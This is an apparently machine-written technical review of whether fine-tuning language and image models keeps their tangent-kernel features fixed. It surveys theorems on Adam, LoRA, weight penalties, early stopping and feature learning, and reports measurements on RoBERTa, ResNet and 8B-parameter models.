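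The more basic limitation is that the theorem guarantees fixed features only as the amount left to learn goes to zero, but developers usually fine-tune a model because its error is not small. If a task isn't natural and pretraining changed the features, the same theory implies that fine-tuning at the pretraining learning rate will keep changing them. The theorem therefore makes kernel behavior plausible for well-prompted, nearly solved tasks, but only measurements can show whether a particular run has it.

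### What changes with Adam

The argument about small errors does not carry over directly to Adam. For the sign-only approximation of early Adam training described earlier, Malladi and colleagues proved that if training shows kernel behavior, each step on an example xₜ changes the output on any input x by about

−η × sign(χₜ) × ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(xₜ; θ₀))

The product of the last two factors is their sign-based kernel. Only the sign of χₜ appears, so the step no longer shrinks as the model's error shrinks. To extend their main theorem to this case, Malladi and colleagues therefore had to assume that the fine-tuning learning rate is lower than the pretraining rate in proportion to χ_max. Developers do usually fine-tune at lower learning rates, but they choose them by trial and error.

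The formula also assumes that each step uses a single training example. With two examples in a batch, Adam takes the sign of their combined gradient. Suppose the output gradients for one weight are 1 on the first example and −1 on the second. If the errors χ are 0.3 and 0.2, the combined gradient is 0.1 and the weight moves down. Swapping the errors makes the combined gradient −0.1 and the weight moves up by the same amount, so a small change in the errors reverses the step. An ordinary kernel cannot reproduce this, because it sums the effects of the examples, each proportional to that example's error. Yang and Littwin point out that a sign-based kernel for single examples is not equivalent to the general case.

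Littwin and Yang (2023), in *Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit*, proved a more general result about Adam and similar optimizers. In the infinite-width limit that corresponds to the neural tangent kernel, the function that plays the role of the kernel depends nonlinearly on the slope of the loss. That slope changes during training, so no single kernel describes the whole run, yet the network still does not learn features. The trained network can therefore still be a linear model on the tangent features at its starting weights, but ordinary kernel regression no longer gives the coefficients that Adam will find.

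### Why LoRA might preserve the kernel

Malladi and colleagues also used the kernel to explain why LoRA often works about as well as full fine-tuning. In LoRA's added term BAx, one matrix starts at zero and the other at random. Suppose B starts at zero. The gradient with respect to A is then zero, and the gradient with respect to B depends on the input only through Ax. For one layer, the entries of the two kernels for inputs i and j are

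full fine-tuning: (hᵢ · hⱼ) × (xᵢ · xⱼ)

LoRA: (hᵢ · hⱼ) × (Axᵢ · Axⱼ)

where xᵢ is the layer's input and hᵢ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. The kernels differ only in that LoRA first multiplies the layer's inputs by a random matrix. By a classic result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection onto enough dimensions approximately preserves all the inner products in a finite set of vectors.

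The rank must be large for this guarantee to be useful. Let c be an upper bound on the squared lengths of the vectors xᵢ and hᵢ. For N examples and rank k, the probability that some kernel entry is off by more than ε × c² is at most 4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4). With 32 examples and a generous ε of 0.5, the rank must be about 360 to bring this probability down to 5%. That is nearly half the width of RoBERTa-base, the model used in the experiments. At rank 8, which the LoRA experiments used, the bound exceeds 1 for any useful ε, so it guarantees nothing. Bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, and low-rank LoRA may preserve the kernel much better in practice. A researcher can check this by computing both kernels before training. But even a perfect match at the start would not show that the features stay fixed afterwards, because the argument assumes that B stays close to zero, and therefore that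 full fine-tuning already shows kernel behavior.

### A penalty on moving the weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues take a more direct approach. They add (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, so that the optimizer pays a price for moving away from the pretrained weights. Let E be the pretrained model's error on the training data, ‖f(θ₀) − y‖, and let L bound how fast the outputs can change as the weights move. After training for time t with squared error, they prove that

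‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE × (1 − exp(−λt))/λ

The loss pushes the weights away from their starting point at a speed of at most 2LE, while the penalty pulls them back at λ times their distance from it. The two balance at a distance of 2LE/λ, which the weights never exceed. With λ = 10, the last factor in the bound stays below 0.1 however long training lasts. Without a penalty, the factor is t, so the bound keeps growing.

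They also bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of the linearized model. If M bounds how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, the gap is at most

2L²E × (4ME/λ + 1) × (t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ)

This bound is less reassuring because, for a large λ, it approaches 2L²E × t, which grows with training time and does not go to zero however strong the penalty is. The bound on distance gives a better argument for fixed features. The gradient cannot change by more than M times the distance, so doubling λ halves the maximum change in the tangent features over a long run. Activations are also smooth functions of the weights in most models, so a small enough distance keeps them nearly fixed too. But the outputs cannot change by more than L times the distance, so the same penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

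Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives some of their results. "Distance" is how far the trained weights moved, and "gap" is the difference in outputs between the fine-tuned and linearized models.

| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
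|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting point, with almost no loss of accuracy up to λ = 10. At λ = 50, accuracy fell by about 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2. The effect on linearity was much weaker. On SST-2, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%, and the gap was larger with a weak penalty than with none. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation. The results support this for strong penalties, but they don't show that the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation ever became nearly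 the same.

The experiments also went beyond the theory by using a different loss, a variant of Adam, and a selective penalty that acts only when moving back towards the pretrained weights would not work against the task. Still, this is the easiest condition to use on a real model. A developer can choose λ, measure how far the weights moved, and compare the network with its linear approximation. The constants L and M are much harder to find for a large model, so the bounds cannot replace those measurements.

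If the features do stay fixed, the starting kernel should help predict how training will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed this kernel on 32 training examples per task and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When they trained the same LoRA matrices on four tasks, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy. The condition number fell from 2,320 on CoLA to 9.6 on a set of IMDb film reviews, while accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. For a large set of Yelp reviews, computing the kernel took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. But the condition number was little help in choosing which layers to train. On Yelp it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across four choices, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that a constant in the formula should have varied with the choice of layers.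 The ranking of tasks is also weak evidence for fixed features, because the starting kernel could reflect how hard a task is even if the kernel later changes.

### Stopping early

A short training run gives the features less time to change. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) builds a theory of transformer fine-tuning on this idea. For squared error and plain gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to 1/d, where d is the width, Sun and Raskutti prove that the tangent kernel on the training data drifts by at most a constant times 1/√d. The gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks at about the same rate. Unlike Malladi and colleagues, they do not need the pretrained model's error to vanish as the width grows.

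Sun and Raskutti's bound on the final error has three parts, which measure how far the model still is from the target, how much noise it has fitted, and how much kernel drift has accumulated. More training reduces the first part but increases the drift, so there is a best time to stop. That time depends on quantities such as the amount of noise and the distance to the unknown target, so nobody can calculate it for a real task. In their experiments, they stopped training when performance on held-out data no longer improved, which is already common practice.

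Those experiments used GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. The theory predicts that a model needs fewer examples for a task when the eigenvalues of its kernel shrink faster. Tasks with faster-shrinking eigenvalues did need fewer examples, both among three regression tasks and among three classification tasks, though some of the differences in eigenvalues were small. Sun and Raskutti computed these kernels at the pretrained weights, so the results do not test whether the kernel stayed fixed during fine-tuning.

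The theory also depends on the strong assumption that pretraining itself was lazy. Sun and Raskutti prove that their pretrained weights lie within a constant times 1/√d of a random starting point. A small region around the pretrained weights therefore fits inside a slightly larger region around the random ones, where the gradient of a wide network is known to change slowly. Malladi and colleagues reject lazy pretraining as a description of how large models are pretrained. They also cite a theorem by Yang and Hu that makes the assumption hard to accept. If an infinitely wide model was pretrained lazily and then given a new random output layer, fine-tuning it gives the same result as training it from scratch, so pretraining would have been useless.

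## What theory shows fixed features cannot do

The theoretical case against fixed features starts with the theorem about lazy pretraining that Malladi and colleagues cite. But that theorem applies to kernels computed at random weights, whereas kernel accounts of fine-tuning use pretrained weights. Those accounts have a different weakness, since under them fine-tuning cannot add a feature that the pretrained network lacks.

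### Why lazy pretraining leaves nothing to reuse

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu studied fully connected networks as their width n grows, with a fixed number of training steps. Under the scaling that produces the neural tangent kernel, training changes each hidden activation by an amount proportional to 1/√n. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit, training leaves the activation kernel unchanged, where the kernel is the inner product of two inputs' activation vectors divided by n. If the output layer is then replaced with a new linear classifier trained on the frozen activations, the result depends only on that kernel, so pretraining has no effect on the result.

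Fine-tuning the whole network doesn't help either if the output layer is new. Suppose, for example, that the last hidden layer has 10,000 neurons with output weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and pretraining shifts each activation by 0.01 in the direction of its output weight's sign. The network's output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the developer replaces the output weights with new random ones of the same size, the 10,000 contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their total is about 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as the layer widens. Yang and Hu proved that the same thing happens when a developer replaces a deep network's output layer. Yang and Littwin later extended the result to Adam and similar optimizers, and called pretraining "futile" in this limit.

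Yang and Hu showed that, for networks with certain smooth activation functions, the activations change if and only if their kernel does in every stable limit they considered. This rules out the possibility that the activations only rotate, which would change their coordinates but not the kernel.

They also trained word embeddings, which are vectors that should be close together for words with similar meanings. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random. In a limit that allows feature learning, the cities separated from the states, and the embeddings did better on word analogies than those from either the kernel limit or finite networks.

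### What a fixed kernel can still transfer

The theorem has an exception when the developer keeps the pretrained output layer, because fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained function instead of a random one. The kernel is the same, but the starting point can matter when there are too few examples to determine the answer.

A model with two fixed features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has weights w = (2, 2) after pretraining. The new task has one training example, x = (1, 0). If the new task is identical to the old one, the target is 2, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the model also predicts (0, 1) correctly. Training from zero weights would give w = (2, 0), which is wrong by 2 on (0, 1). But if the new task reverses the sign of every target, the target is −2 and fine-tuning gives w = (−2, 2). That is wrong by 4 on (0, 1), while training from zero would be wrong by 2.

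Commenters on *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on Yang and Hu, argued over how much this exception matters. ("GP" stands for Gaussian process, a related model that also has a fixed kernel.) The post claimed that NTK and GP models cannot do transfer learning at all. For example, a neuron that detects cars would have to detect them already at its random starting weights, which is extremely unlikely.

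The alignment researcher John Wentworth at first doubted that a network's output could change while its neurons' activations barely changed. He later accepted the proof, but not the post's interpretation of it. One of his objections was that a feature might be a combination of many activations, and some combinations do change. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the sum of the activations, weighted by their output weights, changes by 1. The post's author agreed that such combinations exist, but expected almost all others to barely change.

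The combination in this example is also just the old output, so it doesn't help with a task that needs something else. A new output layer would be slow to learn it. If each activation has a size of about 1, the activation vector has a squared length of 10,000 and the change has a squared length of 1. Gradient descent learns slowly along a direction with so little variation, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of stretched activations.

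St-Arnaud and colleagues made a similar objection and proved it. They showed that if every hidden layer except the last becomes infinitely wide, the inner products between activation vectors in the last hidden layer almost surely change during training. This is compatible with Yang and Hu's result because St-Arnaud and colleagues do not divide the inner products by the width. Without that division, the change in the example has a length of 1. Dividing by √n, as Yang and Hu's measure in effect does, reduces it to 0.01.

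Their experiment is less convincing than the theorem. They trained networks on text with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. The change in the last hidden layer had length 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. But the largest change in any single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, whereas it should fall in the lazy limit, so these networks may have been far from that limit. St-Arnaud and colleagues also point out that Yang and Hu's word-embedding experiment used a linear network with one hidden layer, in which different words start with unrelated activations. This criticism of the experiment is fair, but the theorem covers deep nonlinear networks.

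Wentworth also objected that when many solutions fit the data, the starting point affects which one training finds. The post's author accepted this and revised the claim to say that the kernel does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". For example, if two tasks both involve eyes, transfer helps the kernel only if eyes affect the output in the same way in both. If the sign of the target is reversed, transfer can hurt instead of help, as in the two-feature example. Yang and Hu's experiments support this weaker claim. The kernel limit did far worse than the feature-learning limit on a test of learning new handwritten characters from a few examples, in which the output layer is kept.

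### Random kernels and pretrained kernels

Wentworth had also found a study by Maddox and colleagues in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to work. The post's author read it and found that the researchers had first trained the network in the ordinary way, then computed the kernel from the trained weights. Their result therefore did not show that a kernel computed at random weights can transfer anything.

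A small network shows how much the tangent kernel can differ between initialization and the end of pretraining. Let f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with v starting at 0.1 and both w's at 0. The tangent kernel of an input with itself is 0.01 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the kernel weights x₁ and x₂ equally. Suppose pretraining then fits the network to the function 9x₁. Both v and w₁ grow to about 3, while w₂ stays at 0. The kernel at the pretrained weights is about 18 for (1, 0) and 9 for (0, 1). A linear model on the new tangent features therefore learns about x₁ roughly twice as fast as about x₂, even if the kernel stays fixed from then on.

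Yang and Hu's theorem rules out lazy pretraining in this network, because a lazy network would have kept its original kernel, but fine-tuning from the pretrained weights could still be lazy. Malladi and colleagues can therefore reject lazy pretraining and still defend a kernel account of fine-tuning, in which the kernel uses whatever features pretraining learned.

Such an account takes the inherited values 18 and 9 as given, so it cannot explain how they arose. Even if a pretrained kernel predicted fine-tuning perfectly, this would not support Domingos's broader claim that deep learning only selects from predefined features, because the kernel's success would depend partly on earlier feature learning.

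Kernels at random weights also fall further behind ordinary training on harder tasks. The post's author cited a study that compared ordinary training with a finite network's tangent kernel. The kernel was less accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR images and 18% on a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the post's view. The figures do not measure how a kernel at pretrained weights would perform on the same tasks.

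### How many examples a missing feature costs

A fixed kernel can often represent a function it has no feature for, but it may need very many examples to learn it. Suppose each input x has d = 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the target is y = (u · x)³, where u is an unknown direction of length 1. If we knew u, we could reduce each input to the single number z = u · x and fit a cubic curve.

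The target, z³, is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, 3z and z³ − 3z. The linear part, 3z, accounts for 60% of the variance, and a suitable kernel can learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. The other 40% comes from z³ − 3z, which is much harder to learn. As u varies, the functions z³ − 3z span a space of about d³/6 dimensions, or 171,700 when d = 100. Kernel regression on 10,000 examples can only combine 10,000 functions, one K(x, xᵢ) for each training input xᵢ, and the researcher chooses K without knowing u. These functions can cover only a small part of the space. Averaged over all directions u, they capture at most about 9% of the variance of z³ − 3z for any choice of K, which leaves at least 36% of the target's total variance unexplained. For a polynomial of degree k, the space has about dᵏ/k! dimensions, so a fixed kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples.

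A network that adapts its first layer can use the labels to find u. If its hidden neurons start with input weights close to zero and have a smooth activation function, the first gradient step moves each neuron's input weights along the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. The expected value of this average is 3u. With 10,000 examples, the random error in the other 99 directions has length about 0.4, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and u is about 0.99. If the rest of the network then fits the best cubic curve along the estimated direction, about 3% of the variance remains unexplained. The number of examples needed to find the direction grows in proportion to d, not dᵏ.

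This shortcut relies on the linear part of the target. If the target were z³ − 3z alone, the average of yᵢxᵢ would tend to zero, the first step would give no information about u, and the network would have to find that direction another way. Still, the advantage is not limited to this example. Yang and Hu cite a more general result in which a feature-learning limit, unlike the kernel limit, can find low-dimensional structure in the data with error bounds that do not depend on the number of input dimensions.

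The kernel's disadvantage also depends on the kernel being chosen without knowledge of u. If pretraining involved the same direction, the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights may already favor it, just as the small network's kernel favored x₁ over x₂. Fixed-feature fine-tuning can then be efficient, but it becomes inefficient when the new task depends on a direction that was irrelevant to pretraining.

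### How pretraining changes the cost of each feature

Real fine-tuning often needs some old features and some new ones. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes fine-tuning in a diagonal linear network. For each input dimension, this network has a pair of two-weight subnetworks, one for positive coefficients and one for negative. The trained function is linear, and its coefficient β on each dimension is the difference between the pair's weight products, v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻.

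Three numbers describe how a researcher sets up the weights:

- c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining.
- λ, between −1 and 1, compares the two layers. It is positive if the first layer's weights w are larger and negative if the output weights v are larger.
- γ is the size of the new output weights at the start of fine-tuning.

After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues give both halves of each pair the same first-layer weight, w⁺ + w⁻, and the same output weight, γ. The two halves then cancel, so the network's output is zero when fine-tuning starts. But the first-layer weights still reflect which features pretraining used.

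When a task has fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient flow picks the set with the smallest total penalty, where a coefficient z on a given dimension costs

q_k(z) = (√k / 4) × (1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k))

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²)) + γ²

and β_PT is the coefficient that pretraining learned for that dimension. A larger k makes a coefficient cheaper. Pretraining affects fine-tuning only by raising k on the dimensions it used.

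With λ = γ = 0, a fine-tuning coefficient of 1 and c = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.23 on a dimension with a pretrained coefficient of 1, and 2.95 on an unused dimension. The network will therefore reuse the old dimension whenever possible. If c = 1 instead, the penalties are about 0.10 and 0.12, so pretraining makes almost no difference. This is because of the first-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning. With c = 0.001, they are about 1.0 on the used dimension and 0.045 on the unused one. With c = 1, they are about 1.55 and 1.41, because pretraining adds little relative to the large initial weights.

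A squared penalty favors spreading a coefficient over many dimensions, because splitting a coefficient of 1 into two halves on similar dimensions halves the penalty. A penalty on absolute size stays the same after such a split, so it favors solutions that use few dimensions. For unused dimensions with c = 0.001, splitting reduces the network's penalty by only 12%, but for pretrained dimensions it reduces it by 48%. The same network is therefore close to rich on unused dimensions and close to lazy on pretrained ones. Kernel regression always minimizes a squared penalty, so no fixed kernel can reproduce the preference for few dimensions.

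Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Settings | Approximate penalty | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Sum of \|β\| | Few dimensions, all new |
| Lazy, uses pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | Sum of β² / \|β_PT\| | The same dimensions as in pretraining |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Very large c or γ | Sum of β² | Tasks where neither reuse nor sparsity would help |
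| Rich, uses pretraining | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | Between the first two | A small subset of the pretrained dimensions |

They also prove that a network cannot maximize both its preference for few dimensions and its reliance on pretraining. Changing λ strengthens one and weakens the other. With c = 0.001 and λ = −0.9, the penalties in the example become about 1.05 for the old dimension and 4.11 for the new one. The new dimension's penalty is now only about 4 times the old one's, down from 13 times, but splitting a coefficient across old dimensions reduces the penalty by less, about 29%.

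In this model, λ does not affect the function that pretraining learns. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning because they store it in different layers. If most of the learned function is stored in the output weights, resetting those weights discards it, and the small first-layer weights must grow to fit the new task. Testing a pretrained model's outputs would not show how fixed its features will be during fine-tuning.

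Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new data using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Simulations of diagonal networks matched the predictions. When pretraining had too little data to learn its own task accurately, a negative λ could help even if both tasks used the same dimensions, because it let fine-tuning correct pretraining's errors.

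They then tried to reproduce these effects in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers, which corresponds to a negative λ, improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Larger weights throughout the network reduced that accuracy, as the theory predicts for a large c. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was intermediate. The benefit of small early weights also appeared with Adam, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the new task was recognizing house numbers.

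The activations changed as expected in the "rich, uses pretraining" regime. In the last ResNet layer, they occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions were present before it. In another experiment, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and fine-tuned it with old and new moduli. Smaller initial embedding weights generally led to lower error, and moduli that shared no prime factors with the old ones were harder.

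These checks make it plausible that the scale of each layer matters in nonlinear networks too. They are weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, because Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the image tasks shared, and the early-layer scales did not always rank in the same order by accuracy. Rescaling a layer can also change how well the optimizer works, apart from any effect on which features the network reuses.

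### Adding a feature while keeping the old ones

Every possible feature in a diagonal network is an input dimension that exists from the start, whereas a nonlinear network may have to build a feature that no neuron yet computes. Boursier and Flammarion prove in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) that fine-tuning can build such features without disturbing the old ones. They argue that earlier kernel theories miss this kind of learning because those theories only cover linear adaptation around the pretrained weights.

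The target function is a sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons, each with its own direction in a d-dimensional input space. The pretrained network already matches m of these directions exactly. Its last neuron has a random direction and a very small weight vector, like a neuron left unused in pretraining. Fine-tuning has to turn this neuron towards the missing direction.

No linear model on the starting tangent features can match the target exactly. A ReLU neuron's output bends along the flat boundary where its input crosses zero. The tangent features can bend or jump only along the boundaries of the network's existing neurons, and the target includes a missing neuron that bends along a different boundary.

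Boursier and Flammarion train the output weights so much faster than the hidden weights that the output layer always fits the data as well as the current hidden neurons allow. Under this procedure, each hidden weight vector keeps its length and can only rotate. Its rotation speed is inversely proportional to its squared length, so for the same pull from the data, a vector of length 0.01 rotates 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1. If the spare neuron is short enough, it can turn all the way to the missing direction before the pretrained neurons have noticeably moved.

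The old neurons' output weights do change during training. At first they partly compensate for the missing neuron, and they return to their correct values only as the spare neuron lines up with it. So even here, completely freezing the old part of the network would change the training process.

The main theorem is that, with high probability, the spare neuron converges to the missing direction if the number of fine-tuning examples is at least a constant times d. This number does not depend on m. Learning all m + 1 neurons from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples with any training method. Pretraining therefore not only speeds up optimization but also reduces the data needed to learn something that pretraining never covered.

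The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The inputs are normally distributed, and all m + 1 directions are at right angles to one another.
- Pretraining has learned the m old directions perfectly, and the new task uses all of them.
- Only one direction is missing.
- The output layer trains infinitely faster than the hidden layer, and the spare neuron's length tends to zero.
- m exceeds some constant, and d is at least a constant times m².

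The condition on d makes the spare neuron unlikely to get stuck at one of training's other resting points, because in high dimensions a random starting direction rarely leads to one. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that several spare neurons might make this condition unnecessary, but they have not proved it.

In a small experiment, they relaxed some of these assumptions. They used 20 old neurons, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, with random directions that were not exactly at right angles. Training only the output layer could not reduce the test error below a certain level. Full fine-tuning at a single learning rate fitted the training data almost perfectly but distorted the old features and did worse on new data. Training the output layer first and then the whole network only delayed the distortion. The two-speed method learned the new feature with almost no distortion, though it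 needed many more passes through the data. A penalty on moving the hidden weights, similar to the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used, also worked well. Runs starting from a network they had actually pretrained gave consistent results.

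## Measurements of the tangent kernel in real fine-tuned models

No theorem settles whether an ordinary fine-tuning run keeps its tangent features fixed, so researchers have to measure it. They use three tests:

- For kernel regression, they compute the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, fit the best coefficients to the fine-tuning data, and compare the accuracy with that of the fine-tuned network.
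- For a linearization test, they fine-tune the network normally and put the resulting change in the weights into the first-order Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights. They then compare this linearized model with the fine-tuned one.
- For a kernel comparison, they compute the kernel on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning and measure how much it changed.

A network can pass the kernel regression test and fail the other two. In the small-weight network, which learns to output 3 at x = 1, kernel regression on the starting kernel and fine-tuning both give the function 3x. But the linearized model gives only 2.46x, and the kernel triples from 2 to 6. Kernel regression fits its coefficients separately, so it can match the fine-tuned function without reproducing how fine-tuning got there. A good score means that the pretrained gradients contain enough information to solve the task,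 but fine-tuning may still have changed those gradients.

A fine-tuning run passes the linearization test only if both its steps are nearly linear and its features stay nearly fixed, because the expansion uses only the gradient at the pretrained weights.

### Kernel regression on image and language tasks

Early evidence came from image recognition. In *More than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) ran kernel regression with the tangent kernels of pretrained networks. Malladi and colleagues report that the regression's accuracy was within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning's on several image tasks. This made a kernel account of fine-tuning plausible, but the result concerned only kernel regression.

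Malladi and colleagues applied all three tests to RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and drew five random training sets for each. Most of their tests used fill-in-the-blank prompts, for which their theorem makes kernel behavior plausible. They report that kernel regression solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those consistently showed kernel behavior. On 10 tasks, kernel regression came within 10% of fine-tuning's performance at both dataset sizes.

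The table gives some of their results for 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent on small batches. The last column shows the average change in a kernel entry relative to its size.

| Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression | Kernel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (MR) | 71.9% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 0.37 |
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.66 |
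| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 32.6% | 45.8% | 46.0% | 0.97 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 49.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| What kind of answer a question asks for (TREC) | 27.4% | 93.2% | 77.8% | 9.63 |

On the film reviews, kernel regression did about as well as fine-tuning, but it scored 15 points lower on TREC and 12 points lower on SNLI. Malladi and colleagues attribute these gaps to the prompts. TREC's prompt only puts a blank and a colon in front of the question, which gives little indication that the blank should be filled with "Location" or "Number". SNLI's prompt puts "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between the two sentences, and "Maybe" makes the result ungrammatical.

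Their results without prompts support this explanation for TREC. When they removed the prompt and added a new output layer, kernel regression improved from 77.8% to 81.9% on TREC, while it got worse on nearly every other task. But on SNLI it fell to 50.1%, so even the awkward prompt was much better than none. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model was also well above the one-in-three chance level on SNLI, but close to chance on QNLI, a related task that kernel regression did solve. Malladi and colleagues say that these tasks point to "a deeper mystery" about fine-tuning.

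Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can make up for a worse prompt when kernel regression on the pretrained gradients cannot. With 16 examples per class, they removed the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt, leaving only the blank after the review. Fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.1%, while the accuracy of kernel regression fell from 88.3% to 78.3%.

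Removing the prompt widened the gap on most tasks. Malladi and colleagues report gaps of up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. The 16-point figure is not a reliable estimate, because it comes from a task of recognizing duplicate questions where the kernel's score had a standard deviation of 19 points across the five training sets. The evidence is steadier on other tasks, such as customer reviews, where the gap grew from less than 1 point to 10. A random output layer can't explain the wider gaps, because the researchers first trained the new layer with the rest of the network frozen.

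More data did not generally close the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning. When Malladi and colleagues increased the examples per class from 64 to 512, still using prompts, kernel regression worsened relative to fine-tuning on ten of the 14 tasks and improved on four. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. The largest relative decline was in recognizing paraphrases, where the gap grew from 3.6 to 8.5 points.

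### How much the thresholds allow

The counts of 12 and 8 depend on three thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand. Kernel regression counts as solving a task if it reaches 90% of fine-tuned performance. Linearization holds if the linearized model achieves at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Features count as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel is below 2.0. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that the formal definition doesn't imply particular thresholds, and they urge readers to look at the underlying data.

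The 90% threshold is easy to meet when the pretrained model is already good. On customer reviews, fine-tuning reached 94.3%, so a method needs 84.9% to pass, which is less than the 86.2% the pretrained model scored before fine-tuning.

The linearization threshold at least measures improvement over the pretrained model, but it allows large errors. On SST-5 with the Adam optimizer, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.6% to 48.5%, while the linearized model reached 42.9%. The linearized model comfortably passes the threshold with only 65% of the improvement.

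The threshold for fixed features, a relative change of 2.0, is the hardest to defend because a kernel entry can nearly triple without reaching it. If training in the small-weight network stops when the output reaches 2.9, the kernel has grown from 2 to 5.8, a relative change of 1.9. At that point, the linearized model has recovered 74% of the improvement, and kernel regression fits the target. The network therefore meets the criteria for kernel behavior even though its kernel has nearly tripled.

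The SNLI results suggest that this leniency matters in practice. With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel passed the test in all five runs, with an average change of 0.75, but the linearized model failed in all five. Either a change of 0.75 is too large for the kernel to count as fixed, or the training steps were too large for a linear approximation.

News classification gave the opposite mismatch. With Adam and 64 examples per class, kernel regression scored 85.9% and fine-tuning 86.8%, but the linearized model failed in every run. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task without changing the features much, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and led to more complex training. As with the small-weight network, a fixed-feature solution exists but fine-tuning finds a different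 one.

The evidence on the easiest tasks doesn't depend on lenient thresholds. On SST-2 with Adam, the linearized model reached 88.6% accuracy and the fine-tuned model 89.3%, so the linear approximation accounts for 93% of the improvement. But even on SST-2, the kernel's average change under plain gradient descent rose from 0.39 with 16 examples per class to 0.66 with 64, when training could last four times as many steps. The change also rose on five of the other seven single-sentence tasks. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples may therefore change the kernel more than these small experiments did.

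### Kernel stability in larger models

More recent work has measured the kernel in models about 60 times the size of RoBERTa-base. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing general training examples to help a model learn a specialized field such as law or medicine. The method scores each candidate by its kernel value with examples from that field. The kernel is computed once, before training, so the scores are useful only if it remains a good approximation during training.

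Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. After each of ten passes through the data, they computed the cosine similarity between the current kernel and the starting one. This measure works like CKA without subtracting averages, so 1 means the two kernels are proportional. Most values were above 0.99, and the lowest average over three runs was 0.979.

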